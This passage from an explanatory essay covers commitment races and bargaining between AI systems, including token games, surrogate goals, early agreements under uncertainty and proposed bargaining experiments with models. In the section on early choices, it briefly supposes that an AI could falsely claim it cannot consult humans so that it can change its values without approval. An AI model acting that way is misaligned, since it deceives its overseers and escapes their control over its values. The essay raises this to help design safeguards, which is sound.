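| **Only the second sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. This shrinks the differences between payoffs by the same proportion, so the token game doesn't make greed more tempting. In both versions, a country should choose its navy if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below about 23 percent.

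Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Mature agents might do this, but current language models often don't. Cobben and colleagues found that models chose differently when numerical payoffs accompanied the same story.

They also prove when such improvements exist and how hard it is to find them. There is a fast way to decide whether a token game with lotteries can help. Deciding whether some promise to give up actions would help belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast.

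For two players, a token game can't help if two or more of the payoff pairs they might reach are already efficient, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The exception is when a single outcome is at least as good for both as everything they might reach. Token games therefore can't help in the report's first worked example of Chicken, where one driver committing and the other yielding gave 5 and 1. That pair is efficient, and so is the pair with the roles reversed. The seaway dispute is different because the countries have options they would normally reject, and a lottery over those options can make both better off.

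The drivers could still agree to replace only the crash if each could prove what it would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can prove this, an improvement exists whenever they might reach an inefficient outcome. But such proof is much harder to provide than a piece of paper. A player known to follow a published recommendation might be able to provide it, but an AI that was still changing its mind would find it difficult.

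### How early choices could rule these remedies out

All parties gain from safe Pareto improvements, so capable agents have a reason to adopt them, and DiGiovanni expects they probably will. But early AIs or their developers could make this impossible by mistake, or leave other agents with no reason to take part.

Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AIs killed all humans, the surviving AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people. The exception would have to be hard to abuse, since an AI that wanted to change its values might falsely claim that it couldn't reach anybody.

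The order of decisions may also matter. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal first, its successor will dislike the event that opponents threaten when it chooses its demands, so it has a reason not to provoke them. If the AI fixes its demands first, knowing that it will later redirect threats towards something harmless, it has less reason to moderate them. Other agents may foresee this and refuse to cooperate. An AI that postponed all its commitments could therefore miss the best time to make a useful one.

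Trying to prevent such mistakes could also backfire, for instance by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to focus on clear reasoning errors rather than change how models bargain in general.

### Agreements that can't wait

Some agreements are possible only while the parties are still uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to house insurance, which an owner can't buy after the house has burned down. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China, made before either knows which of them will gain decisive power from advanced AI.

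Suppose two AI systems each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or only 1, and each values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 and from 100 to 10,000 are both hundredfold increases. An agreement to take 5,000 each would be far better for both.

The opportunity to share shrinks as the two sides learn more about who will win. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it will want at least 3,981 units, so an even split still suits it. At 95 percent it will want at least 6,310, which is more than half. Once it is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

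This is a good argument against postponing every commitment, but it supports deals that both sides negotiate and sign, whereas in a commitment race each side binds itself without the other's consent. The two sides could still race before negotiating such a deal, because at even odds each would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves room for either to commit first to a larger share. Being in the same position does give them an obvious reason to settle on half.

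Forethought admits that a deal between great powers would be hard to enforce. The two sides might grow at the same pace so that neither could win by suddenly breaking the agreement, or they might jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold it. Each could also hand decisions to AI systems that would retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, but that would require the kind of irrevocable commitment that an immature AI might get wrong.

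Early deals could also be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought considers letting an impartial judge cancel deals that were clearly foolish given what people could have known at the time, and limiting how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to a tenth of their future resources. It also suggests short agreements that the parties later renegotiate. But renegotiation favours whoever has become stronger by then, and the parties might race to get into the best position for it.

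An immature AI could use similar safeguards. It might agree to share one kind of resource for a few years and leave the rest open. If the terms turned out badly, the mistake would affect only that resource, and only for those years. But the AI would also lose some of the insurance that made an early deal worthwhile.

### What would show that the remedies work

Researchers could test these remedies by adding them to the experiment proposed earlier, in which two models bargain over computing time and choose when to lock in their demands. Some pairs could make only irrevocable commitments. Others could also choose a waiting period, or a clause that replaces the worst outcome with a milder one. If immature agents can use the remedies, fairly weak models should choose them without being told to, even when they are in a hurry.

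A cushion could make each clash less harmful but still raise the average loss, if it leads models to demand more. Suppose that without a cushion, models clash in 10 percent of negotiations and lose 20 each time, for an average loss of 2. If a cushion halves the loss from each clash but models then clash in 25 percent of negotiations, the average loss rises to 2.5. The researchers should therefore compare the models' demands with and without the cushion, and also tell some models in advance that their opponent won't use one.

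In another test, researchers could wait until a model had chosen a revocable demand, then reveal that some opponents use a different standard of fairness, which the model had overlooked. A model that benefited from open-mindedness would reconsider if such opponents were common, without giving in to everyone who merely claimed to be one. The researchers should also include opponents trained to exploit each remedy, since a waiting period or an exception that works between two cooperative models may fail against them.
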